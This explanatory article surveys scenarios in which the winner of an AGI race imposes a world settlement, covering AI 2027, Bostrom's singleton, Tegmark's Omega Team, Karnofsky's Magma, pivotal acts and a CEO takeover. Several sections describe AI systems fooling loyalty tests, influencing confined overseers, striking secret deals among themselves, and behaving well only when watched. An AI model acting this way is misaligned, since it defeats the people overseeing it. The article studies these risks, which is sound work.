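# Scenarios in which the winner of an AGI race imposes a global settlement

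## What a settlement imposed by a race winner is, and what it assumes

Some forecasters expect the race to build advanced AI to end with one side setting the terms for everyone else. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known version, is a month-by-month scenario with two endings. In the more hopeful one, an American AI and a weaker Chinese AI strike a secret deal in July 2028. Around 2030 the AIs help topple the Chinese Communist Party in a bloodless coup, and countries then join a world government under obvious American control.

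AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The race winner is the state, coalition or company that first holds AI strong enough to make rivals accept demands they could previously refuse. The first to build AGI may not be the winner, because its rivals might still be able to refuse its demands. The winner's lead is how far it is ahead of the runner-up, measured in months of progress, research speed or compute (the computing power used to train and run AI). A settlement is a lasting arrangement among powers that ends the race. The powers may agree to it, the winner may coerce them into it, or the winner may install it by overthrowing a rival.

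A winner's settlement differs from a treaty that rivals sign while the race is still open. The *AI 2027* team has since recommended such a treaty. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, which delays superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, speaks in Axios' *First look* (2026) of spreading the development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Such a treaty depends on verification, which lets each party check that the other is complying. Either party can still walk away, but doing so has much worse consequences for the loser once the race has a winner.

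### From a lead of months to a "singleton"

The argument behind these endings is older than the current AI boom. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set it out in *Superintelligence* (2014). He starts from the intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that results when AI does the research that improves AI, and he models it with one ratio:

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the skilled effort applied to improving it, and R is how hard the system is to improve. At first, nearly all of O comes from human engineers. Past what Bostrom calls the crossover, most of O comes from the system itself, so each improvement increases the effort that goes into the next one.

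Bostrom supposes that a constant human effort c doubles a system's capability I every 18 months. Steady doubling on constant effort means that resistance to improvement is falling as 1/I, which gives dI/dt = cI. At the crossover, the system starts to add its own effort, and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable. Bostrom offers this only as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on how resistance changes as capability grows. If resistance were constant and the AI did all the work, growth would be only exponential. If resistance rose faster than capability, progress would slow even with the AI doing all the work.

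A faster takeoff widens the gap between competitors. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* give Bostrom's categories for the time from human level to superintelligence, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one far less. Suppose a moderate takeoff lasts one year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. If one project starts six months ahead, it finishes in month 12, while its rival reaches the crossover only in month 15. The leader then has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to allow complete world domination.

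To judge how large a lead is realistic, Bostrom looked at six Cold War technologies and found gaps between the superpowers of roughly one month (putting a person in space) to 60 months (missiles with several separately aimed warheads). Such gaps would be decisive if takeoff lasted days but would hardly matter if it lasted decades.

The holder of such an advantage might still leave its rivals alone. States rarely risk everything for a chance at much more, many leaders accept moral limits, and nobody can be sure how an unprecedented, irreversible move will turn out. Bostrom expects these considerations to restrain a superintelligent AI less than a human organization. However, a temporary advantage also creates pressure to act. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, compares the situation to the early atomic bomb. A country that knows its rival will have the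 same weapon next year can either use its advantage now or lose it.

If the holder does use it, the result may be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to suppress any threat to its supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that enforced itself everywhere. It could solve problems that independent powers cannot, such as arms races between them. But if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it, because no outside state remains to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. Good enough surveillance might also make it permanent. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

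Much of the doubt about this argument concerns whether a lead would become overwhelming. In a reply published in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that new technologies usually spread. He argued that a small group with a better method still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, and normally gains more by selling the method than by keeping it to itself. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A commenter objected that the team would only need to overpower the world's armies, not its whole economy. Christiano answered that a thousandfold gain would still leave the team smaller than those armies, and that a firm that grew so rich would more likely have its assets confiscated.

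That reply applies most strongly to a company acting alone, because a superpower with a large share of the world's compute needs a much smaller multiple. Grace raises a different difficulty, which applies to superpowers too. If copies of an AI worked for many different owners, AI could outproduce the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage.

It is less clear whether a slow takeoff could also produce a winner. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that it could, but he later added a note that the original argument "made a big mistake". The case for a decisive lead therefore still depends heavily on a fast takeoff.

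### Four kinds of settlement

The mildest kind of settlement is a bargain offered from a position of strength. The winner keeps its advantage but offers its rivals a share of the benefits as an alternative to being left behind. The rivals still have to agree, so the terms must be better for them than what they could get by refusing or fighting.

A winner could skip the offer and forbid rival projects. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, coined the term "pivotal act" for using an aligned AI to halt every competing project. The winner could enforce a ban without anyone's consent, and in principle could leave the rest of a rival's affairs alone. But it would need very good detection because, as Bostrom observed in *Superintelligence*, a state can monitor a few large projects much more easily than it can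 stop all the small ones.

Another kind of settlement is a bargain between AIs, and *AI 2027* is the main example. The AIs negotiate and divide the future according to their relative power, and the humans on either side may hear only part of what was agreed. Such a deal could hold without trust between governments, as long as the AIs can hold each other to it. It would then serve the AIs' actual goals, which may or may not match those of the governments.

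The most extreme settlement is overthrow, in which the winner replaces the rival's government, perhaps through what Alexander calls "bloodless regime change". The rival's leaders would lose all their power even if the method were gentle, so they have strong reason to fight it while they still can.

A bargain can be followed by an overthrow. In *AI 2027*, the settlement starts with a bargain between AIs and ends with an overthrow that China's leaders never agreed to. A government that receives a generous offer has to consider whether an overthrow will follow, and the winner may be unable to reassure it. Scholars of war call this a commitment problem, in which a state cannot make a believable promise not to exploit power it will hold later.

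### The three assumptions

All four kinds of settlement require the winner's AI to be aligned, the lead to be large enough and to last, and the rival not to attack, steal or catch up in time.

Alignment is the property of an AI that it pursues the goals its developers intended. Without it, the AI will set the terms of the settlement instead of the human winner. Alignment is hard to check because a capable system might behave well only while it expects someone to be watching. Developers can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, but this helps only as long as that reasoning matches what drives its behavior. *AI 2027* acknowledges that its hopeful ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions about alignment.

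Alignment would not be enough for a good settlement either. An AI that faithfully serves a small committee can impose an arrangement that everyone outside the committee hates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues more generally against the idea that solving alignment would solve every other problem.

Sources differ on how large a lead the winner needs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the technological gap in the Gulf War, when the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. In *AI 2027*, the leading company starts only three to nine months ahead of its competitors. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, the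 AI Futures Project, the leader has two strong American rivals only one month behind. The group chose this gap because it saw several companies competing for first place at the start of 2026.

A one-month lead might still be plenty if AI is doing the research. The usual measure is the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week yields a week and a half of progress. At 100, a 30-day lead is worth more than eight years of research at the human pace, unless diminishing returns set in first.

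Diminishing returns may well set in. *AI 2027* gives the example of a field that human science would exhaust after another five to ten years of work. AI that sped up research 100-fold would reach the same limits in about 18 to 37 days, and a rival running at half that speed would reach them 18 to 37 days later. In that case, the lead would matter only for what the winner could do in those few weeks, and factories and armies take time to build.

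The rival can launch a preventive attack, using missiles or sabotage now to stop the leader from becoming stronger later. It can steal the leader's trained model by copying it, because the model is a large computer file. Or it can keep working on its own AGI. The essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that a side that believes it is losing, rightly or wrongly, may see a threat to its existence and respond in extreme ways. A leader could therefore provoke an attack even if its advantage was never going to be decisive.

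The three assumptions need to be judged together, because satisfying one makes another harder to satisfy. A developer that stops to check its AI loses part of its lead, and a lead large enough to allow this is the kind that frightens the other side into acting.

### What a written scenario can and cannot show

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but they still say that "much of this is guesswork".

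Writing a scenario with dates and quantities is useful because it shows that someone can describe a path to the outcome without contradicting themselves, which most talk of "winning the AI race" does not do. It also exposes where things have to go right by chance. This scenario acknowledges some of those places, attributing its hopeful ending partly to luck and partly to virtuous people winning power struggles.

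None of this makes the path likely. The team first wrote the other ending, in which the race continues, because it seemed to them the most plausible. They then went back to the branching point and looked for the most likely way to reach an outcome in which humans stay in control. Because they chose that outcome in advance, finding a plausible route to it is only weak evidence that it would happen.

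Length is a further problem, because every added step can make a story more vivid and makes it less probable. Suppose that a winner's settlement needs six things to happen: an American developer reaches AGI first, its AI turns out to be aligned, its lead becomes decisive, China does not attack, China does not steal the model or catch up, and the final terms hold. Give each step a 70% chance, on the condition that all the steps before it have already happened. (The figures are purely illustrative and nobody's estimate.) The chance of the whole sequence is then

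0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.12

or about 12%, though a reader would have found every single step more likely than not. At 90% a step the total is 53%, and at 50% it is under 2%.

The condition matters because these steps affect one another. An aligned superintelligence, for instance, would presumably be good at guarding against theft. Estimating each step in isolation and then multiplying could therefore give a result that is much too high or too low. The 12% also covers only this one route to the ending. China might instead reach AGI first and later fall behind, or steal an early model and fail to make use of it, and each such variant adds something to the ending's total probability.

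## Scenarios in which one company takes control

In three well-known scenarios, a company is in the lead instead of a state. A company has no army, and its government could shut it down, so each author has to explain why nobody stops it.

### The Omega Team

*Life 3.0* (2017), by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, opens with a short story about a group called the Omega Team. Nautilus reprinted the story as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omegas work inside a large technology company, where they encourage other employees' belief that the team is decades away from AGI. In fact, they have almost finished an AI called Prometheus. It is poor at many things, but they built it to be extremely good at programming AI systems, and they expect it to improve itself and then learn everything else.

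The Omegas switch Prometheus on at nine on a Friday morning. It programs slightly worse than its makers but vastly faster, and by ten it has finished its first redesign of itself. That evening they put it to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. Prometheus writes narrow programs that pass for human workers. Each dollar the Omegas spend on cloud computing brings in more than two dollars about eight hours later, so their money can double three times a day. They limit their earnings to about a million dollars a day because earning more would attract attention.

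The Omegas next open a media website with animated series, a week after the launch. It earns $10 million a day within a month and more than $100 million a day after three months. They then send Prometheus's research reports to human engineers at several sites, telling the engineers at each one that the reports came from colleagues at another. Firms they secretly own release better batteries and cheap solar panels, and another starts testing a cancer drug on patients. Within two years they also have the best computer hardware in the world, which they keep for Prometheus.

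Politics takes longer, and in the first year the Omegas launch free news channels that lose money on purpose and win trust through good local reporting. About two years after the launch, the channels start to persuade viewers, calming old conflicts and promoting democracy, free trade, open borders, lower taxes, and cuts to armies and state services. The unstated aim is to weaken every existing power. Omega companies take over the services that governments drop, and voters are grateful. Winning them over is cheap, because the poorest half of humanity had earned only about 4% of the world's income.

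Parties with this program win one country after another, running candidates that Prometheus picked. An alliance of Omega companies, officially a humanitarian body, gains a budget larger than those of all governments combined and gradually becomes a world government. A few dictators hold out until coups or uprisings topple them. The settlement overthrows the existing governments, although most of the people they governed voted for the change. The story ends with a single power running the planet, and Tegmark leaves open what the Omegas intend to do with their control.

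The Omegas never align Prometheus. They don't know how its goals will change as it rewrites itself, so they confine it. The main system has no internet connection. The programs it writes for Mechanical Turk run inside a simulated computer that lets in, for example, one audio file and lets out one transcript, and the Omegas erase its memory after every job. This might stop software from escaping, but it does little to stop Prometheus from influencing the Omegas through its advice. Prometheus draws up the growth plan, the blueprints for new data centers and the news strategy, and the Omegas carry them out because they can't do better themselves. An AI with its own goals could pursue them through these plans while still confined. According to Impett's *Prometheus Wired*, Tegmark insists that Prometheus would break free sooner or later.

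Tegmark gives no figure for the lead, but it is effectively unlimited because no other AGI project appears during the years the takeover takes. The established powers resist, but they don't know whom they are fighting. Old industries compete with each other for bailouts, the Omegas have adopted the political right's slogans, and the left likes much of what they have done.

### Magma and the decision to deploy

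Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy, described a less fanciful case in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022). A "nearcast" is an analysis of what people should do if transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the world) arrives soon, in a world much like today's. His fictional company, Magma, has good reason to think it can build such AI within a year. It then has six months to two years before anyone else has much chance of deploying it.

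Magma may cause the catastrophe itself if it deploys its AI and the AI turns out to have the wrong goals, which Karnofsky calls action risk. But if Magma holds back, someone less careful may deploy a similar system, which he calls inaction risk. *Racing through a minefield* (2022) presents the same dilemma to a wider audience.

Before it has an AI that it trusts, Magma works on alignment and protects its model from theft. It also tries to slow the race by making deals with competitors, even by merging with them or letting them own shares in Magma, so that they gain if it wins. It publishes evidence of how dangerous the systems are. Karnofsky also imagines a monitoring body, the IAIA, that tracks AI projects and pushes to shut down dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to an agency backed by a treaty.

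Once Magma has a powerful AI that it believes is aligned, it uses the AI mainly for defense. The AI finds and repairs security holes, watches for misbehaving AIs, and helps align its own successors. Magma might also sell its best products only in countries that let the IAIA inspect their AI projects, which would give governments a reason to comply.

All this could fail if alignment methods that worked on one system stop working on a stronger one, or if attack turns out to be so much easier than defense that a few dangerous systems do enormous damage. In that case, Karnofsky would have the IAIA urge governments to suppress AI development by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military force. As a last resort, he can imagine Magma deploying a system that might be catastrophically misaligned, on the grounds that the alternatives are worse. He wants a high bar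 for this, because whoever decides will be biased toward thinking the world is better off if they go first.

By default, Karnofsky wants the same governments to go on ruling the same populations. But if several powers make credible attempts at permanent domination, Magma might help a coalition win that it considers beneficial, or the IAIA might broker a compromise in which different powers govern different parts of the world.

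The company in this scenario relies on alignment methods already known in 2022 and applies them with unusual effort. They include giving the AI accurate feedback, searching for situations in which it behaves badly and training it on them, and having AIs check each other. Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) discusses why these methods might or might not work. In *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, two forecasters considered his scenario and estimated Magma's chance of avoiding an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25% and 56%. They also thought that doubling the effort spent on reducing the risk would change it by only 3% and 0.4% respectively, in relative terms. These are two people's guesses, but they concern a careful company with months to spare, and conditions in most of the other scenarios are less favorable.

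Rivals react in this scenario, which is the main difference from the Omegas' story. Some join in, while others carry on and have to be outcompeted or stopped. Karnofsky also warns that approaching governments could backfire if they decide they should deploy the most advanced AI they can before their own rivals do.

### The pivotal act and the objection to planning one

Karnofsky's drastic measures go through governments. Yudkowsky's "pivotal act" is more direct, because the developer has its AI do one thing after which nobody can build a dangerous AI. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, defines the term as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately strict, so that researchers can't apply the term to any project that might help a little. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars wouldn't qualify,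 because dangerous AI projects would continue. Preventing all hostile superintelligences would qualify, even if only for a time. A world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technology is a borderline case, so even the Omegas' victory might not qualify.

Yudkowsky argues that such an act has to be forceful, because an AI weak enough to be harmless is also too weak to stop other people from building a dangerous one. His example of a forceful enough act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train most AI.

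In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first company with AGI should shut down all the others by force. They argue that AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully. If the first developer succeeds but lets other projects continue, one of them will probably get it wrong, so the first developer should use its AI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch largely accepts the premises but says that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the first developer doesn't have to stop the other projects itself. He says that well before AGI, a company will have surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can help bring in regulation.

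Critch also thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. People change jobs and talk, so competitors will learn that the company is willing to attack them. They will fear for their property and even their physical safety, and they will race harder and take more risks. The company itself has to hire people who can tolerate an "us against the world" attitude, and its employees may stop trusting each other as it grows. If it gets hold of a powerful technology, it will be under pressure to use it before competitors can shut it down or defend themselves. Critch wants humanity to have some way to disable hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AGI companies to be the ones planning to build it.

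The effect on the race can be put in a small model. A forum post, *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics*, supposes that two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. Racing causes a catastrophe with probability p, worth −1 to both. Otherwise a developer gets u₁ if its own AI wins and the smaller amount u₂ if the other's does, and the winner immediately controls all further AI development. The post's author did not check its results carefully, but one of them is easy to derive. Suppose that the other side is already racing, that joining in gives even odds of winning, and that it adds nothing to the risk of catastrophe. Then the gain from joining is

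(1 − p)(u₁ + u₂)/2 − (1 − p)u₂ = (1 − p)(u₁ − u₂)/2

This is positive for any p short of certain catastrophe, as long as the developer prefers its own victory. The size of the temptation depends on the gap between u₁ and u₂. A company widens that gap for its competitors if it announces that it will destroy their hardware, which lowers their u₂, and narrows it if it gives them shares, as Magma might. One commenter on *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* doubted that the gap was large, because the leading labs don't know what they would do with so much power and might well end up doing much the same thing.

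Two months after his first post, Critch proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). Many states and companies could each build part of what he called an AI immune system: a much more secure internet, plus devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers that appear to be running rogue AI. No single actor would have to change the whole world at once or appear to be about to do so.

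Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to acknowledge frankly that such things are scary. Another commenter asked what would happen if the system were in the United States and the suspected AI were in China or Russia.

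The reply weakens Critch's example more than his objection. Enforcement against an unwilling country requires force whether one company or forty states supply it, and Critch admits that coordinating so many parties might fail. But a company may still make the race worse by planning to use force, even if someone will eventually have to use it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether outsiders will act in time. One critic of Critch's first post later conceded that governments had moved "marginally closer" to stopping AI work over the following year, but still expected no ban.

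Thomas Cederborg argued in a 2024 post, listed in the forum index *Pivotal acts*, that even shutting down all competing projects might not gain much time, because of time pressure inside the winning project.

### A chief executive with a loyal AI

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) uses the setting of *AI 2027*. By July 2027, the fictional leading AI company, OpenBrain, has hundreds of thousands of AIs that program better than any human. The CEO expects the government to realize soon how powerful the AIs are and push him aside. He wants to stay in control, both because he wants a good future for humanity and because he likes being in charge. In August he secretly has the company's AIs made loyal to him.

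Soon afterwards, the government puts OpenBrain under an Oversight Committee of officials and company representatives, on which the CEO has only one vote. But the AIs are already loyal to him, and each generation passes that loyalty on to the next.

In early 2028 the CEO moves against the other American developers, who are three to six months behind. His AI and the committee persuade the government to combine the country's compute in a single project, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The rival CEOs don't trust him and demand that their own AIs inspect his for hidden loyalties. The government agrees, but by then OpenBrain's AI is so much more capable that it can fool the tests. Officials attribute the rivals' remaining doubts to envy, which the rivals do feel.

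He can then take power without a coup. The AI writes his speeches, promotes favorable stories about him on social media and quietly undermines his opponents. An ally wins the presidency in 2028, and the CEO becomes something like a shogun, with the president as a powerless emperor. China, whose AI is weaker but still superintelligent, wants to divide Earth and space into spheres of influence. Its diplomats negotiate with the CEO first, and the American president and Xi Jinping shake hands on the deal afterwards. A footnote adds that if OpenBrain's AI were much stronger than China's and defense had no great advantage over offense, the CEO might take over the whole world instead.

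Members of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, put the probability that a CEO uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, provided that AIs don't take over themselves. The scenario depends on alignment working even though nobody can check an AI's goals. Kastner acknowledges that these conditions are in tension, because it is hard to be sure that training gave an AI the right goals if nobody can tell what its goals are. The CEO can't distinguish an AI that serves him from one that is using him and will turn on him later, so he has to be unreasonably confident to go ahead.

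The plot also works only if one company is well ahead, because several companies at about the same level could keep each other in check. A lead of three to six months looks generous compared with the one-month lead in the same group's 2026 scenario.

Readers disagreed about how plausible the quiet rise to power was. A commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* guessed that slightly biased media and minor sabotage could multiply the odds of success by ten at most. A 1% chance, for example, would rise to only about 9%. The commenter doubted that even TikTok could have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in power. Kastner answered that the CEO starts with prestige, and that an AI that knows what everyone wants and can influence them all in a coordinated way might succeed with no more political skill than the best humans. After another reader pointed out that *AI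 2027* makes this AI "wildly superhuman" at politics, the commenter put its chance of success above 50% but was still unsure how much such an AI could do.

### If the project is discovered halfway

The Omegas' CEO warns his team at the outset that powerful governments would do almost anything to shut them down or, preferably, steal their code. They might even resort to kidnapping. No government finds out in the story, so Tegmark does not show what would happen if one did.

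Suppose a state finds out about Prometheus during the first weekend. The system sits in a single room, and the team's only advantage is its software. Police could seize the machines, and a foreign intelligence service would need only a copy of the software. States would then race each other from the level Prometheus had already reached, and the idealists who built it would have no say.

Discovery after two years would be more complicated. By then the Omegas have data centers around the world and own the most trusted news channels. But every data center is in some government's territory, and the patents and bank accounts have value only if courts enforce the Omegas' rights to them. Viewers trust the channels partly because they don't know who owns them. Christiano's point that a firm this rich would probably have its assets confiscated applies well to the Omegas. They are safe only near the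 end, when armies have shrunk and most governments depend on them.

Keeping the secret also slows them down. They limit their earnings on Mechanical Turk and avoid realistic human actors in their films, and every delay gives others more time to notice. Journalists and competitors already suspect a strong AI within months of the launch. If the chance of exposure were 5% a month, the chance of keeping the secret for three years would be 0.95³⁶, or about 16%. At 1% a month, it would be about 70%. Both rates are invented, but they show how low the monthly risk must stay for a plan to remain secret when it takes years and involves lawyers, spokespeople and thousands of engineers.

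The CEO in Kastner's scenario has less to hide, because everyone knows that OpenBrain has the strongest AI. The only secret is whom it obeys. If the Oversight Committee learned the truth in late 2027, it could remove him fairly easily. Dealing with the AIs would be harder, because they do most of the company's research, and taking them out of service could lose the company its lead of three to six months. The committee would be tempted to keep them running and make them loyal to itself. If China found out first, it would have good reason to expose the CEO, though Washington might well dismiss the warning, as it dismissed the rival CEOs.

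Magma would lose the least from discovery. It guards its model and methods, but it tells governments and competitors what it can about the dangers, so they know roughly what is coming. They also have time to respond by joining the IAIA, speeding up their own projects or trying to steal Magma's work.

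## Scenarios in which the United States and its allies win and then offer terms

Kastner's CEO and Tegmark's Omegas succeed because governments don't realize in time what a company has built. In *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that Washington would notice in time and take over. Four months later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a similar way of winning, which he called an "entente". In both proposals, a coalition of democracies gets well ahead in AI and then offers other countries a share of the benefits if they stop competing. Both men are arguing for a policy, so their proposals have much less plot than *AI 2027*.

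### From startups to a government project

In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner likens letting a startup develop superintelligence to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expects the government to react as it did to Covid in early 2020, when the United States went from dismissing the danger to shutting down within weeks. In his scenario, AI first outdoes people with PhDs at solving problems and earns the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year, which he expected in about 2025 or 2026. Then something frightening happens, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own or investigators finding Chinese spies inside the leading American labs.

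In this forecast, officials are asking by 2026 or 2027 whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI. The labs agree more or less voluntarily to merge, perhaps in a joint venture with the cloud companies that works for the Pentagon much as Boeing does. Congress spends trillions of dollars on chips and power. By 2027 or 2028, a core team of a few hundred researchers has moved to a secure site. The intelligence explosion is under way about a year later, and the project has superintelligence by 2030.

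Aschenbrenner doubts that any private firm could protect its model once stealing it became the top priority of Chinese intelligence. He also thinks that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government without the help of employees, most of whom AIs would have replaced. Competing labs would find it hard to slow down together at a dangerous moment. He isn't confident that the government would handle any of this well. The atomic project began badly. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to get only $6,000 for his research, and in 1941 the American committee in charge spent months ignoring a British finding that a bomb was inevitable.

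It is too early to judge the forecast. Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated the frontier in September 2026, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### Why years of lead allow caution and months do not

Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could still catch up. In *The Free World Must Prevail* he noted that Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, though at two to three times the cost for the same performance. He thought a state could afford this. Manufacturing the processor accounts for less than 5% of what Nvidia charges for a chip, so tripling that cost would add less than 10% to the price. Electricity looked like a tighter limit, since he expected the largest data centers to need 100 gigawatts, but China had added about as much generating capacity in the previous decade as the United States has in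 total.

That left algorithms as the main American advantage. He thought they might soon be worth as much as ten or even a hundred times more computing power. But spies could wipe out the advantage, because an insider could explain the essential recipe in an hour-long phone call.

He wants a long lead mainly so that the United States can use some of it. It might delay its project by six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure its AI is safe. The delay would put it four months behind if it had a two-month lead, but it would still be 18 months ahead if it had a two-year lead.

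The leader could also keep going but move much of its compute to alignment research. Suppose this halves its speed while the rival continues at full speed. The lead then shrinks by half a month every month, so a lead of L months lasts

L / (1 − 0.5) = 2L

or four months for the short lead and four years for the long one. The halving is an invented figure, and the formula ignores the fact that slower progress now means weaker AI researchers later. Theft would end either lead at once.

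If the race is close, Aschenbrenner expects the United States to go through the intelligence explosion as fast as it can because it fears China will do so first. Both sides would keep inventing weapons that upset deterrence, and even a narrow American win would probably be "a pyrrhic victory".

He doesn't think an early treaty could prevent this, because governments that fear superintelligence will also see that a few months could leave them permanently behind. He argues that the superpowers could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building some more would have gained little. A world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because a country with a secret crash program could beat everyone else. He thinks an AI treaty signed during the intelligence explosion would have the same weakness.

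### The offer to China

In Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States offers China a deal once it is clear that the United States will decisively win. He argues that China, knowing it can't win, will have no option but to negotiate. The United States guarantees not to interfere in China's affairs and shares the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China accepts safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology. He wants the offer to be generous because a cornered China might otherwise make a last military attempt to sabotage the American project.

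*The Project* extends the offer to many other countries, including some that are not democracies. They would give up their own superintelligence projects, commit to deploying AI safely, and accept limits on technology that also has military uses. The coalition would promise never to use superintelligence to attack them.

A smaller group of allies would build the AI together. Aschenbrenner wants Britain for DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and NATO for its industry. His model is the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their nuclear research and promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. He hopes the allies would also restrain the United States. He accepts enforcement against countries that refuse the offer, and names Russia, North Korea and Iran as governments that should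 be stopped from using their own superintelligence to build dangerous weapons.

Aschenbrenner relies on the precedent of nuclear power, where the United States helped other countries with peaceful uses and they agreed not to build bombs. He calls this the only path "that's been shown to work", but it worked mostly on countries without the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed the Soviet Union and China to keep their weapons. In 1946 the United States had made an offer closer to Aschenbrenner's, the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union turned it down.

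Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence gives the winner far more power than the atomic bomb did. It might find the quietest submarines, send millions of mouse-sized drones to disable missiles on the ground, and build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. But that makes the commitment problem worse, because China would be relying on a promise of noninterference from a country that could disarm it without heavy losses. Aschenbrenner objected to early treaties because either side could break out of them. After an American victory, the United States could prevent other countries from breaking out, but no country could prevent it from doing so.

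China might therefore prefer to act before the offer comes. In the chapter's last footnote, Aschenbrenner says there will be a big incentive to disable the enemy's data centers before one side pulls away for good, which contradicts his claim that a losing China could only negotiate. China could still attack until American defenses can stop its missiles and sabotage. The long lead might give it more time to do so, because the United States would be visibly winning but still vulnerable during the months it spends on safety.

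Some critics think that describing the race this way helps cause it. *Against Aschenbrenner* disputes his claim that he is only describing what will happen. It draws on Nathan Sears (2023), who argued that 20th-century efforts to remove existential threats fell short because governments treated the threats as matters of national security instead of dangers to all humanity. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies have promoted the idea of a race in newspaper ads, industry papers and congressional hearings, and cites evidence that the idea misrepresents China's AI priorities. If that is right, a government project on Aschenbrenner's scale might give China its main reason to start its own. That would not make his plan unworkable, but it would make the long lead harder to keep.

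### The entente

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about what AI could do for health, the economy and everyday life, but a short passage proposes an entente, a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries. The coalition would then use its lead in AI to gain "robust military superiority".

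The strategy pairs military strength with an offer to share the benefits of AI. The coalition would extend those benefits to "a wider and wider group of countries" (quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*) in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become more isolated. Eventually even the worst adversaries would do better to accept the same bargain than to compete with a stronger opponent. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

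Aschenbrenner would wait for one decisive moment and then approach China, while Amodei would win over other countries first and rely on their number for much of the pressure on China. Amodei's approach might alarm Beijing less, because it would face no single deadline. It would also give China years to make counteroffers, and countries with good reasons to trade with both sides might refuse to choose.

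The two offers also make different demands. Aschenbrenner asks China to give up superintelligence and promises to leave its government alone. Amodei asks the countries that join to support the promotion of democracy, which the Chinese Communist Party could hardly do without endangering its own rule. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he urged democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports. He also wanted them to provide channels of information that autocracies couldn't block. Chinese leaders who had read this would be unlikely to believe that accepting the bargain would leave them in power.

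Amodei worries about what the winners might do at home. In the same essay, he rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance and propaganda against a democracy's own citizens, and he fears that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Current Affairs, an American political magazine, calls his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and objects to entrusting such power to the current American president. Whoever governs the coalition's leading members when it wins would set the terms, so its intentions in 2024 don't determine how it would treat its rivals.

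### Tegmark's objection

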